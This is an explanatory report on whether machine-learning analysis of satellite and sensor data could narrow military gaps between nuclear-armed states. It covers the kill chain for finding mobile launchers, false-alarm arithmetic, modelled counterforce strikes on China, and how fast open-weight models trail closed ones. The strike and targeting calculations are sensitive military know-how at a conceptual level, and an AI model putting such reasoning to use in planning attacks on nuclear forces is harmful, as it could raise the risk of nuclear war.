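# Can AI-driven data analysis even out military power between nuclear-armed states?

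## Nuclear deterrence and the work of finding targets

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Nine states have such weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The threat works only if enough weapons would survive the attack, so these states try to keep some of their forces where an enemy cannot find or destroy them, and their enemies search for those forces. For decades that search depended on people studying photographs and listening to recordings. Machine learning, a family of computing methods that find statistical patterns in past data and apply them to new data, can now do part of this work much faster. AI-driven data analysis is the use of machine learning to detect, identify, track and connect things of military interest in large amounts of data.

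If all nuclear-armed states can obtain such analysis, will the military gaps between them narrow, or will the states with the most sensors, computing power and weapons pull further ahead? If the gaps did narrow, would the resulting balance be stable?

*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), allowed that a dominant power could use AI to further weaken a smaller rival's deterrent, or that the smaller rival could use it to improve its own forces and correct the imbalance. Much depends on what "even" means, since two states with equal software could still differ in what they can destroy or in how safe their own weapons are.

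### Retaliation, and how to prevent it

Second-strike capability is a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. It depends on what would survive the attack, which may be far less than the state's full arsenal. Three hundred warheads at a single airfield might provide no second strike, while forty on a submarine that nobody can find would provide a formidable one.

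Counterforce is an attack on an adversary's nuclear forces, meant to destroy them or limit the damage they can do. The attacker may use nuclear weapons or, against some targets, accurate conventional ones. A disarming strike is a counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate with enough force to deter. Nobody knows exactly how much force is enough, but a larger arsenal leaves the victim with more warheads after an equally effective attack. Destroying 95 percent of Russia's roughly 4,400 usable warheads would leave 220, about as many as the United Kingdom owns, while destroying the same share of North Korea's 60 or so would leave three.

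A state's counterforce capability therefore varies with its opponent and the circumstances. In *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, Leitenberg (2026) describes it as the result of an interaction between two opposing forces, which depends on the accuracy and explosive yield of the attacker's weapons, the hardening and dispersal of the defender's, and whether one side has already struck the other.

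Nuclear forces survive mainly through hardening and concealment. Hardening means putting a missile in a reinforced underground silo, so that only a very close explosion will destroy it. Concealment means moving and hiding missiles. Mobile launchers, which are vehicles that carry, raise and fire ballistic missiles, can leave their garrisons and disperse along roads or into forests. Ballistic-missile submarines carry long-range nuclear missiles and survive by staying undetected. States also keep many weapons of different kinds, so that no single failure exposes the whole force.

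Hardening has lost much of its value. Lieber and Press (2017), in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, used unclassified models to estimate that a warhead from an American submarine-launched missile had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, compared with about 90 percent for recent warheads. If an attacker aimed two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, about 166 silos would survive at the 1985 odds and two at the later odds. These are model results, and they assume that the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive, though a government with good early warning might launch them first. Even so, a fixed position that an enemy knows is far more vulnerable than it used to be. Survival therefore depends more on concealment, which an enemy defeats largely by collecting and interpreting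 data.

### What stability means

Analysts judge changes in nuclear forces by their effect on strategic stability. As the Carnegie Endowment (2019) summarizes it, the United States and the Soviet Union defined this in 1990 as the absence of incentives for any country to launch a first nuclear strike. The idea goes back to worries about surprise attack in the late 1950s. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026), a discussion of the economist Thomas Schelling's work, includes the historian Benjamin Wilson's view that none of Schelling's nuclear ideas mattered more.

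Strategic stability still has no agreed definition. Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in the New START arms control talks, counted three broad uses of the term (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). The narrowest is the most useful for judging sensors and software. It refers to a situation in which nuclear-armed rivals have no incentive to strike first and little incentive to build up their forces.

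First-strike stability depends on how much better it is to strike first than to strike second. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, a study for the RAND Corporation, compared how a state would fare if it struck first with how it would fare if it waited and risked the enemy's first strike. A leader gains little by striking first if retaliation would be ruinous either way, but waiting looks reckless when a first strike would destroy most of the enemy's weapons. Kent and colleagues considered first-strike stability a more demanding criterion than deterrence. Two states may deter each other in calm times and still both have reason to strike first once war seems likely.

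According to *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a single missile that carries several warheads, each with its own target, can threaten the missiles in up to ten silos. A government that keeps valuable missiles in silos may then feel pressure to launch them early in a crisis, before it loses them.

Writers disagree on whether "crisis stability" differs from first-strike stability. Pollack (2017) treats the two terms as synonyms, while Karpavičiūtė (2019), in *Strategic Stability*, lists them separately. When writers separate them, first-strike stability concerns what the opposing forces could do to each other, and crisis stability also includes the people in charge, who may be frightened, short of time or misled by a faulty warning.

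Arms-race stability means that states have no incentive to build up their forces, and it can fail without a crisis. Kristensen and Korda suggest that nuclear-armed states may be modernizing their forces mainly because each wants to keep a secure second strike as its adversaries improve. A rival's better search tools could also prompt a state to modernize.

### The forces to be found

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. "Usable warheads" are those in military stockpiles, whether on missiles, at bases or in storage. The term excludes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

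| State | Usable warheads | Land-based missile launchers | Missile submarines | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 324, in silos and mobile | 13 | 60 bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 400, in silos | 14 | 65 bombers |
| China | 620 | about 340 in silos, 230 mobile | 6 | 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | none | 4 | 50 fighters |
| United Kingdom | 225 | none | 4 | none |
| India | 190 | 88, mobile | 3 | 48 fighters |
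| Pakistan | 170 | 126, mobile | none | 36 fighters |
| Israel | 90 | 50, basing undisclosed | 5, with cruise missiles | 50 fighters |
| North Korea | 60 | mostly mobile, total uncertain | none operational | none known |

For Russia and the United States the launcher columns cover long-range forces only. About 1,800 Russian and 200 American warheads belong to shorter-range weapons.

Warhead totals are a poor guide to how many targets an attacker would have to find. The United Kingdom normally has one submarine at sea, carrying about 40 warheads, while its other boats are in port or under repair at known locations. Finding the submarine at sea would matter more than any number of satellite pictures of its base. Pakistan has over a hundred mobile launchers but stores its warheads separately, so its storage sites would be targets too. American silos require no search, and are protected by their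 number and the possibility of launching on warning. Better analysis therefore threatens some forces much more than others.

Outsiders also have less official information about these forces than they did a year ago. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to extend it largely to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American doubts about whether the US arsenal was large enough given China's buildup. Kristensen and Korda now have to work without the official data on deployed forces that the treaty's declarations had made public.

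### From raw data to an attack

To find a mobile launcher that has left its garrison, an attacker must first collect data that might reveal it. This is part of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the collection and processing of information about an adversary's forces from satellites, aircraft, sensors and other sources. Cameras need daylight and clear skies, but radar satellites can work at night and through cloud. Antennas may also pick up the launcher's radio traffic.

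The attacker then has to detect that something is there, perhaps a long vehicle at the edge of a wood, and identify it as a missile launcher rather than a timber truck or a decoy. Next, the attacker must locate it precisely enough for a weapon to hit. Because the launcher can drive away, the attacker must also track it until the weapon arrives. After half an hour without contact, a launcher moving at 40 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometers of its last sighting, an area of up to about 1,250 square kilometers. After the strike, the attacker must assess whether it worked and whether the target needs another. Armed forces often call this sequence the kill chain.

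Machine learning helps most with detection and identification, which are usually limited by the number of trained people available to look at images. It can also support location and tracking by combining data from different sensors and matching a vehicle from one image to the next. For assessment, it can compare before-and-after images. Chernavskikh (2024), in SIPRI's *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, lists silos, aircraft and mobile launchers among the targets that such improvements might help a military detect and track.

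The first step and the strike change much less. Software can suggest where a satellite should look next, but it cannot analyze images that were never taken. It may improve a missile's guidance, but a state still needs the missile, which still takes time to reach its target. Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025) similarly argue in SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* that, even with AI, a successful counterforce strike against hardened and dispersed targets takes large conventional or nuclear forces. Militaries also need time to adapt. Perry World House argues that they gain from a technology mainly by building it into their training, doctrine and routines, which takes longer than acquiring the software.

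Because every step in this chain must succeed, improving any one of them has limited value. If, for illustration, each of the six steps from collection to strike succeeds 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence succeeds 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent, of the time. Perfect detection and identification would raise that to 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. An attacker who wants to disarm an opponent would still need near certainty against every launcher at once.

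### How a machine reads an image

A computer stores a satellite image as a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each point. An image-recognition system passes these numbers through a neural network, a long series of simple calculations with many adjustable values, called parameters. The network then produces a score for how closely the image matches the pattern for, say, a missile launcher.

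At first the scores are useless. Developers train the network on images that people have labeled to show which ones contain launchers and where. For each image, the training program compares the network's scores with the label, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the scores begin to match the labels. The developers then test the network on labeled images that were not used in training, because good results on the training images don't show that it will work on others. Applying the finished network to new images is called inference.

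SIPRI notes that "learning" is a slightly unfortunate word for this because it invites a comparison with human learning. Training fits the network's parameters to its examples without giving it any understanding of what a missile is for. If those examples all show launchers on dry summer roads, the network may fail to recognize the same vehicles in snow or under netting.

Training examples are often scarce. SIPRI wrote in 2020 that a system might need millions of pictures of one type of object, and no intelligence agency is likely to have that many of a rare Chinese or North Korean launcher. Chernavskikh describes a newer method that eases the problem, in which developers train large networks called foundation models on enormous general collections, then adapt them to a special task with far less data. Labeling the data still costs money. In 2024, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency,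 which analyzes satellite imagery, planned to spend $700 million on labeling over five years.

Any such system will sometimes miss a launcher that is in the image and sometimes raise a false alarm by reporting one that isn't there. Operators can change the score at which the system raises an alert. Lowering this threshold catches more launchers but also flags more timber trucks, and raising it does the reverse. For an attacker planning a disarming strike, a miss may leave a missile that survives to retaliate. A false alarm wastes an analyst's time or, if nobody catches it, leads the attacker to waste a weapon on the wrong target.

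False alarms become a serious burden when the target is rare. For example, a country might have 100 launchers spread across a million image tiles, with at most one launcher in each tile. A system that finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags one empty tile in a thousand would produce 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in twelve would be real. A second, independent sensor could help. If it confirmed 90 percent of the real launchers and 1 percent of the false alarms, the list would shrink to 81 launchers and about ten mistakes. An analyst would find this list far more useful, but it would omit 19 of the 100 launchers, including nine that the first system had found.

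## What an even balance would mean

A prediction that AI will even out military power could refer to parity of tools, capability or security. Rivals have parity of tools if their analysis software is equally good. They have parity of capability if each can find and destroy the same share of the other's nuclear forces, and parity of security if both are equally confident that enough of their own forces would survive an attack. Parity of tools does not guarantee parity of capability, which in turn does not guarantee parity of security.

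Two states with equally good software can still have unequal military capabilities, because an attack requires more than software. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists what a state would have to do simultaneously to disarm a major power: stop the victim from launching on warning, destroy the victim's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. If North Korea obtained software as good as the Pentagon's, it would still have almost no satellites to supply images for analysis, and too few warheads to target the American silos alone.

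Two states with equal capability can still be unequally secure if one has a much larger arsenal, as Russia does compared with North Korea. Two states can also be equally secure without being equal in anything else. Britain could destroy only a small part of Russia's nuclear forces, while Russia could destroy every British submarine in port. But as long as the one British submarine on patrol stays hidden, both governments can count on being able to retaliate.

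### Differences, ratios and thresholds

Whether a gap has narrowed also depends on how one measures it. The Pentagon estimated that China had 200 warheads in 2020 and 600 in 2024, according to the Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026). *Raising the minimum*, an earlier paper from the think tank Defense Priorities, calculated that if China's arsenal grew from 350 warheads to a projected 1,000 in 2030, the American lead would fall from about 11:1 to 4:1. But if the United States kept about 3,700 warheads, its numerical lead would fall only from 3,350 to 2,700, or by roughly a fifth. The paper calls such ratios "deceptive" because it takes very few deliverable weapons to deter.

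What matters more for deterrence is whether the weaker state can still retaliate, which is a threshold. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, quote Thomas Schelling's version of it from 1960, in which stability requires that neither side could destroy the other's means of retaliation by attacking first. Miles (2023), in *Implications of China's Nuclear Expansion for Strategic Stability*, writes the condition as an inequality. In simplified notation it is

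N − L ≥ D

where N is the number of warheads that a state has deployed at the start, L is the number it loses when the two sides attack each other's nuclear forces, and D is the number it needs to inflict "unacceptable damage" on all its adversaries. L includes warheads that the state fires at enemy forces, because it cannot use them again. The size of the opponent's arsenal appears nowhere in the inequality. It matters only insofar as a larger arsenal can cause larger losses.

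Nobody can measure D, and Miles notes that some people consider one or a few warheads enough, while others think it could take hundreds in some circumstances. Nobody can know L in advance, so in practice the threshold is a matter of odds. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu 2013) distinguishes assured retaliation, in which some weapons would survive even a surprise attack in peacetime, from first-strike uncertainty, in which an attacker cannot be sure of destroying everything. It cites a rule of thumb from Denis Healey, a former British defense secretary, that American retaliation needed only 5 percent credibility to deter the Russians but 95 percent to reassure the Europeans. Healey was talking about American willingness to retaliate, but the same applies to the chance that weapons survive, because odds that would frighten an attacker may still be far too low for the defender to feel safe.

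An attacker may care how many enemy weapons survive even when it cannot destroy them all. Glaser and Fetter (2016) distinguish deterrence from damage limitation, the effort to reduce the harm a state would suffer in a nuclear war. Cutting an enemy's retaliation from 80 missiles to 10 could save millions of lives, even though the enemy would not be disarmed.

### The same software with 200 launchers and with 20

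Suppose state A has 200 launchers, state B has 20, and both receive identical AI. The AI raises the probability that an attack by either state would destroy any given enemy launcher from 0.60 to 0.95. Suppose also, for now, that each state has enough weapons to attack every enemy launcher, and that whether one launcher survives doesn't affect the odds for the others.

The average number of survivors is the number of launchers multiplied by each launcher's chance of surviving. For A it falls from 80 (200 × 0.40) to 10 (200 × 0.05), and for B it falls from 8 to 1. The chance that nothing survives is the probability that a given launcher is destroyed, raised to the power of the number of launchers. After the change, this is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, for B and 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.004 percent, for A.

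| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of surviving launchers | 80 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Chance that none survives | practically zero | 0.004% | 0.004% | 36% |
| Chance that at least five survive | practically 100% | 97% | 95% | 0.3% |

The two states now have parity in tools and, by assumption, in capability. The ratio between their surviving forces is still ten to one, although the difference has shrunk from 72 launchers to nine. If it takes five surviving launchers to deter, A remains almost certain to have them, while B has gone from fairly safe to almost certain to fall short. If one launcher is enough, B still has a 64 percent chance of being able to retaliate, which is well above Healey's 5 percent but well below his 95 percent.

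After the change, A's chance of losing everything is about the same as B's was before it. To get back to that level of safety by building more launchers, B would need about 200, ten times as many as it has.

The assumption that B can attack all of A's launchers is also generous. If each launcher carries one missile with one warhead, B has 20 shots. On average, these would destroy 12 of A's 200 launchers at the old odds and 19 at the new ones, leaving A with 181 launchers instead of 188 and B with nothing left to fire. The software also lets A destroy seven more launchers, using only 20 of its 200 missiles, but those seven are most of the eight that B could previously have expected to keep. With realistic numbers of weapons, A can therefore destroy 95 percent of B's force, while B can destroy less than 10 percent of A's with the same software. B could put several warheads on each missile,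 but it would then lose more warheads with every launcher that A destroyed.

### When launchers are lost together

In a real attack, launchers would probably not survive or be destroyed independently of one another. Wu points out that states, especially weaker ones, usually keep their mobile missiles in garrisons in peacetime, where a surprise attack could destroy many at once. Wu also wrote in 2013 that Chinese missiles could launch only from sites that troops had surveyed beforehand. An attacker that destroyed all those sites could disable launchers it had never found. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) believe that China stores nearly all its warheads separately from the launchers. If so, damage to a few depots or roads might keep many launchers from being armed.

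The attacker's failures would be linked too. If the same software analyzes every image, a new kind of camouflage netting could hide dozens of launchers at once, and a broken data link could blind the whole operation.

Suppose the attacker's system works very well nine times in ten, destroying each launcher with a probability of 0.99. One time in ten something goes badly wrong, and the probability drops to 0.59. The average probability is still 0.95, and an average of ten launchers still survive for A and one for B. But the chance that nothing survives rises from 0.004 percent to about 12 percent for A, and from 36 percent to about 74 percent for B. In the extreme case, a state's launchers either all survive or are all destroyed. The chance that nothing survives is then 95 percent for both states, and A's additional 180 launchers do not reduce it.

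Linked losses also make a serious failure more likely. If the losses were independent, at least five of B's launchers would survive only 0.3 percent of the time. With the linked odds, at least five would survive nearly 10 percent of the time. An attacker might have a much better chance of complete success against B but also a much higher risk of facing several missiles in return. It would have trouble estimating either probability because it could not rehearse the whole attack on the real target.

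### Arsenals, basing and territory

Wu lists four ways to make retaliation certain. A state can build a very large number of weapons, keep at least one very quiet submarine on patrol at all times, keep missiles in silos ready to launch on warning, or keep mobile launchers moving at random. Moving launchers at random is very hard in practice, and launching on warning risks starting a war over a false alarm. Better data analysis mainly threatens the submarines and the mobile launchers.

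Some rivals have arsenals much closer in size than A's and B's. If India and Pakistan each lost 95 percent of their mobile launchers, as in the thought experiment, India would keep about four of its 88 and Pakistan about six of its 126. With similar sensors and enough weapons, identical software might make the two states almost equally able to destroy each other's launchers, but each would have far fewer surviving launchers than before. India could also hope to keep a submarine hidden, an option that Pakistan lacks.

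The same software can be valuable to one rival and nearly useless to the other, depending on how each bases its missiles. If the United States, Russia and China all had the same program for recognizing mobile missile launchers in satellite images, the United States could use it against both rivals. Russia and China could use it against each other but not against the United States, which has no nuclear missiles on road-mobile launchers. The United States could also use it against North Korea, which has far fewer launchers to lose than Russia or China.

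A breakthrough in finding submarines would have the opposite effect, hurting Britain and France most and the United States considerably. *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) lists submarines and missiles together as mobile targets that AI and new sensors can help to track. But the sensors that find a truck on land may be of little use against a vessel deep underwater, so the ability to track one would not guarantee the ability to track the other.

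Miles estimates that submarines carry about 70 percent of deployed American missile warheads. With only half of the submarines at sea, however, less than 40 percent of the warheads would survive a surprise attack. An attacker would still have to find several boats to destroy those. If a state has only one boat on patrol and an enemy has a 5 percent chance of tracking and sinking it, the state has a 5 percent chance of losing its entire second strike. With two boats on patrol, the chance would be 0.25 percent if the odds of losing each boat were independent.

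Software searching a larger country has more ground to cover, so it would raise more false alarms. With tiles of one square kilometer and one false alarm per thousand empty tiles, a complete search would produce about 120 false alarms in North Korea, 800 in Pakistan, 9,600 in China and 17,000 in Russia. Analysts could exclude places that a heavy vehicle cannot reach, so the gap between large and small countries would be smaller in practice.

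A large territory also gives a launcher more room to hide. If a launcher moving at 40 kilometers an hour goes untracked for three hours, the area to search grows to about 45,000 square kilometers, which is more than a third of North Korea but less than half a percent of China. Roads and launch sites limit where launchers can go in both countries, and North Korea's mountains and tunnels partly make up for its small size.

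Distance can protect weapons even when an enemy knows where they are. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that American conventional cruise missiles lack the range to hit silo fields deep inside China. Small countries don't have enough territory to put silos that far inland.

### Models of an American strike on China

Researchers have modeled this kind of unequal contest in most detail for China and the United States. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) used a simplified model of nuclear exchanges to test China's forces against those of the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. Wu concluded that China's ability to retaliate had been, and remained, "far from assured". Because China had relied on those forces for deterrence anyway, Wu inferred that its standard for effective deterrence was very low.

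*Hope Springs Eternal* (Milne, 2017) models an American strike on the forces that China was likely to have in 2018, including 53 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. It assumes that a war is already under way and that all the mobile launchers have left their garrisons. In the model, the United States uses only warheads from submarines and cannot track dozens of moving targets at once, so it has to spread several warheads over the area each launcher could reach during the missiles' flight of about 14 minutes.

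At least 40 Chinese warheads that could reach the continental United States survived an attack by four submarines with 363 warheads, and at least 30 survived an attack by seven submarines with 636. When the same seven submarines carried 1,056 warheads, they destroyed all the intercontinental missiles unless China had also deployed half as many decoys as real launchers. American intelligence was equally good in all three cases, and only the size of the attack changed. An attacker with the same intelligence but a third as many warheads as in the largest strike could not have disarmed China.

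Better analysis could reduce the number of warheads needed. In 14 minutes, a launcher moving at 40 kilometers an hour could reach any point within an area of about 270 square kilometers. If the last sighting were already half an hour old when the attacker fired, the area would be about 2,700 square kilometers. Software that processed images half an hour faster could shrink the target area by 90 percent, if a satellite had taken a picture at the right time. A state with few warheads would benefit too, but it might still have too few to cover all the launchers.

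CSIS reran Wu's 2020 model with China's forces in 2025 and a larger force projected for 2035. The model assumes China would send its mobile launchers to underground sites in a crisis, which gives American sensors several opportunities to detect them. It projected that no missile silos would survive a strike on the 2025 force, and at most two or three would in 2035. Very few mobile launchers would survive a peacetime attack. Even if they were on high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads.

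These results assume that American surveillance will keep improving, and they rely on cautious assumptions about how reliably Chinese warheads work. Together, these assumptions offset much of the growth in China's arsenal, so in two of the three strikes, a larger force in the 2030s has no more surviving warheads than Milne found for a much smaller one. CSIS also considers China's submarines too noisy to add much. In a crisis they would probably have to stay in protected waters, from which their missiles could not reach most of the United States.

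A strike that left China with thirty 425-kiloton warheads would hardly be disarming by most standards, because those warheads could devastate American cities. But advocates of stronger missile defenses hope to intercept attacks of about that size. CSIS still judges that an American attempt to disarm China would be dangerous and very difficult. If the United States held half its deployed arsenal in reserve against Russia, an attack on China would use too many of the remaining warheads. Conventional missiles might already be in short supply, and American aircraft searching for launchers could not count on controlling the skies over China.

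China has expanded its nuclear force since Milne's study. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists 132 launchers for China's two main types of mobile intercontinental missile, compared with the 53 mobile launchers in Milne's model. China also has about 340 silos. CSIS argues that the silos add little to China's ability to retaliate because so few would survive, but destroying them would use up a large part of an attacker's arsenal. At two warheads per silo, this would take 680 of the 1,056 warheads in Milne's largest strike. That would leave 376, about as many as in Milne's smallest strike, which failed to disarm a force with fewer than half as many mobile launchers. Without better tracking, even Milne's largest strike would probably fail to disarm China's present force.

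Many of those silos may contain no armed missile. China has about 320 new silos, and Kristensen and colleagues could account for the Pentagon's estimate of its stockpile only by assigning them up to 160 warheads. An attacker that could identify the silos without armed missiles might save more than 300 warheads by not targeting them. China could make the silos more useful by launching their missiles before an attack arrived, but CSIS counted only three Chinese early-warning satellites in orbit.

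China is still far from numerical parity. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, and Kristensen and colleagues point out that even the 1,500 warheads earlier projected for 2035 would be less than half the current American stockpile. Equal numbers would not necessarily bring equal security. Miles estimated in 2023 that about 80 percent of China's force was on relatively survivable platforms, but that this share could fall to about 35 percent if China filled 300 new silos and put several warheads on each missile to reach rough parity with the United States and Russia.

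If China expanded its arsenal, it could have more warheads that are hard to find even if they made up a smaller share of the total. Eighty percent of 500 warheads, about the number the Pentagon attributed to China in 2023, is 400. Thirty-five percent of 1,300, roughly the number Miles counted on American missiles, is 455. China could more than double its arsenal and gain only about 55 warheads that are hard to find. In Miles's model, mobile launchers and submarines at sea always survive an attack. If an attacker could destroy 95 percent of the warheads on them, as in the thought experiment, the 400 would shrink to 20 and the 455 to about 23.

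## The argument that AI analysis narrows the gaps

In the thought experiment, a state with 200 launchers and a state with 20 received the same software, and the larger force came out ahead. Analysts who expect AI to narrow military gaps focus instead on differences in trained staff. The richest militaries employ thousands of people to study images, radar tracks and intercepted signals, while poorer ones can afford only a few. If software can do most of this work, a shortage of trained people no longer keeps a state from knowing where its rival's forces are.

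The argument has four premises:

1. Weaker states lack analysis more than they lack data.
2. They can buy or gather useful data cheaply.
3. The software spreads quickly because commerce drives its development.
4. Weaker militaries can adopt it at least as well as the leaders.

### The smaller of two quantities

A state can use only the data that it has both collected and analyzed. Its usable intelligence is therefore the smaller of two quantities:

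U = min(C, A)

where C is the amount of data the state collects in a given period, A is the amount it can analyze in that period, and U is the amount it can use.

Suppose two states each buy the same 60 units of satellite imagery a day. The stronger state has enough analysts to read 20 units and the weaker state only 2, so the stronger has ten times as much usable intelligence. Both then acquire software that can read several hundred units a day. Each now reads all 60, which triples the stronger state's usable intelligence, increases the weaker state's thirtyfold, and leaves the two equal.

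The two programs don't have to be equally good for the gap to narrow. If the stronger state's software finds 90 percent of the launchers visible in the imagery and the weaker state's finds 60 percent, the ratio is 1.5 to 1, which is still much closer to even than before.

A state that can obtain only 2 units of data a day, and already analyzes both, gains nothing from software that could analyze 600. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the states in question can obtain more data than they can analyze.

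### Who is short of analysts

*Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (Davis, 2019) describes information overload as a problem for American intelligence agencies as well, because they receive more images, signals and reports than their staff can study. The Pentagon created Project Maven, its best-known program for analyzing drone video with machine learning, to deal with this backlog. If the stronger state in the example had been collecting 600 units a day and reading 20, the software would have raised its usable intelligence to 600, and the ratio between the two states would have stayed at 10 to 1.

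Defenders of the argument can reply that a leading power spreads its attention over the whole world. The United States watches Russia, China, North Korea and many other places, while Pakistan mainly needs to watch India. If only a tenth of the stronger state's 600 units covered the region where it confronts the weaker state, the two states would again be equal there, with 60 units each. This reply is stronger in peacetime than in a crisis, when the stronger state could point more of its satellites at the region. It is also stronger for air bases and storage sites than for mobile launchers, because a tenth picture of the day adds little about a fixed site but may show that a launcher has moved.

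The argument fits some nuclear-armed states much better than others. North Korea mainly lacks data, because it has so few satellites. France, Britain and Israel have money and advanced industries but far fewer people than the largest powers. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argues that technologies that replace labor with capital are especially attractive to such countries, and mentions Israeli investment in AI to analyze video and predict rocket launches. A shortage of analysts may well limit these three countries more than a shortage of data.

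### Data for sale

Private companies now sell the kind of satellite images that only a few governments could once obtain, and the Chinese company MizarVision has published labeled images of American forces. Public sources can add to this imagery. Davis describes work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in which neural networks search images, text and video for signs that a country is developing weapons. Machine learning can also combine public trade and financial records with secret intelligence to expose smuggling networks.

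A state that buys its data depends on the seller. The company may refuse an order, or its government may forbid the sale. Both are most likely during a war, when the buyer most needs the pictures. The buyer also has little control over when a satellite passes overhead, so a picture of a mobile launcher may arrive too late to be useful.

A buyer can partly protect itself against losing access by mapping garrisons, tunnels, depots and bridges over years of peace. These sites don't move, so the map would remain useful after sales stopped. Several countries also have satellite companies, so a state that loses one supplier may find another. Neighbors such as India and Pakistan can also use drones and ground antennas near their shared border, which are cheaper but would reveal much less about forces deep inside the other country. Purchased data can therefore greatly narrow the gap in knowledge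 of fixed sites, but it helps much less with launchers on the move.

Developers also need training data, which is harder to buy. In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz argues that having the right data usually matters more than having a lot of it. China's records of its huge population would do little to train military software. The United States, already the leader, has an advantage because decades of war have given it records of conditions similar to those in which such software would operate.

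Horowitz sees generative adversarial networks as a partial substitute for real examples. In these systems, one network produces artificial examples and another tries to tell them from real ones, so that both improve. Some real examples are also easy to get, because China and North Korea parade their missile launchers through their capitals, where satellites can photograph them. But parades offer only a narrow set of examples, and artificial ones may repeat their makers' misunderstandings of the real objects.

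### Why some military technologies spread quickly

Horowitz's adoption capacity theory explains the spread of a military innovation by how much money and organizational change it takes to adopt. The theory offers a way to judge how fast AI analysis will spread.

The first financial consideration is unit cost. Aircraft carriers are so expensive that only rich and powerful states have them. AI is unusual because most of its cost comes at the start. Training an advanced system can take enormous computing power, but the finished system is software that takes far less to run.

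The second factor is whether the technology has a commercial or a military origin. Railroads gave nineteenth-century armies a new way to move troops, but companies built them all over the world to carry goods, so no army could keep the advantage to itself. Stealth technology, which makes aircraft hard to detect by radar, has no commercial market, and few states have managed to copy it. Image recognition, like the railroad, has a commercial market. Horowitz points out that a program that tags vacation photos and one that labels drone video perform the same underlying task. In 2015, Google released TensorFlow, its software for building such programs, to the public.

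The organizational difficulty of adopting an innovation depends on how much a military has to change. Adoption is hard if the innovation alters what the organization regards as its main job or threatens the status of the people who run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force. A state may therefore own a technology for years without making good use of it.

The first state to adopt an innovation keeps a lasting advantage if the innovation spreads slowly, but that advantage shrinks if others can copy it quickly. Horowitz's theory of how military innovations spread suggests that AI analysis should spread fast, because it is commercial in origin, cheap to run, and mostly helps people do existing jobs. Horowitz was more tentative about AI in general, and described a possible future in which the most important military AI has no commercial counterpart and does not spread. The theory was also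 designed for major military innovations.

Even image recognition needs some changes before a military can rely on it. Horowitz notes that military versions need better protection against hacking and deliberate deception. They also need labeled pictures of enemy launchers, which no company has a commercial reason to collect. Commerce therefore spreads a general ability to interpret images and text, but each military has to add the protection and the labeled pictures itself.

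### How far open models trail closed ones

Since Horowitz wrote, researchers have begun to measure how quickly that general ability spreads. Companies offer closed models only through their own services, so they can refuse a customer or monitor how the customer uses the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, or weights, so anyone can download the model, adapt it and run it on a private network. The time open models take to match closed ones is a rough measure of how long a leading company's advance stays out of reach of a government the company will not serve.

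*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open and closed models by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a general index of AI ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. The closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, had since reached 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

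The research group Epoch AI has its own general index and lists its findings in *Open-weight models*. One of its researchers, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models' hacking skills. So did the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Source and date | Ability measured | Lag of open models |
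|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best Chinese model | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best American model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |

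The furniture test comes closest to image analysis, though it is still very different from finding missile launchers. It uses 60 photos of three pieces of IKEA furniture under construction. The models' scores rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. At that pace, a seven-month lag would mean a score about 36 percentage points lower, which would be a serious handicap in a search for targets.

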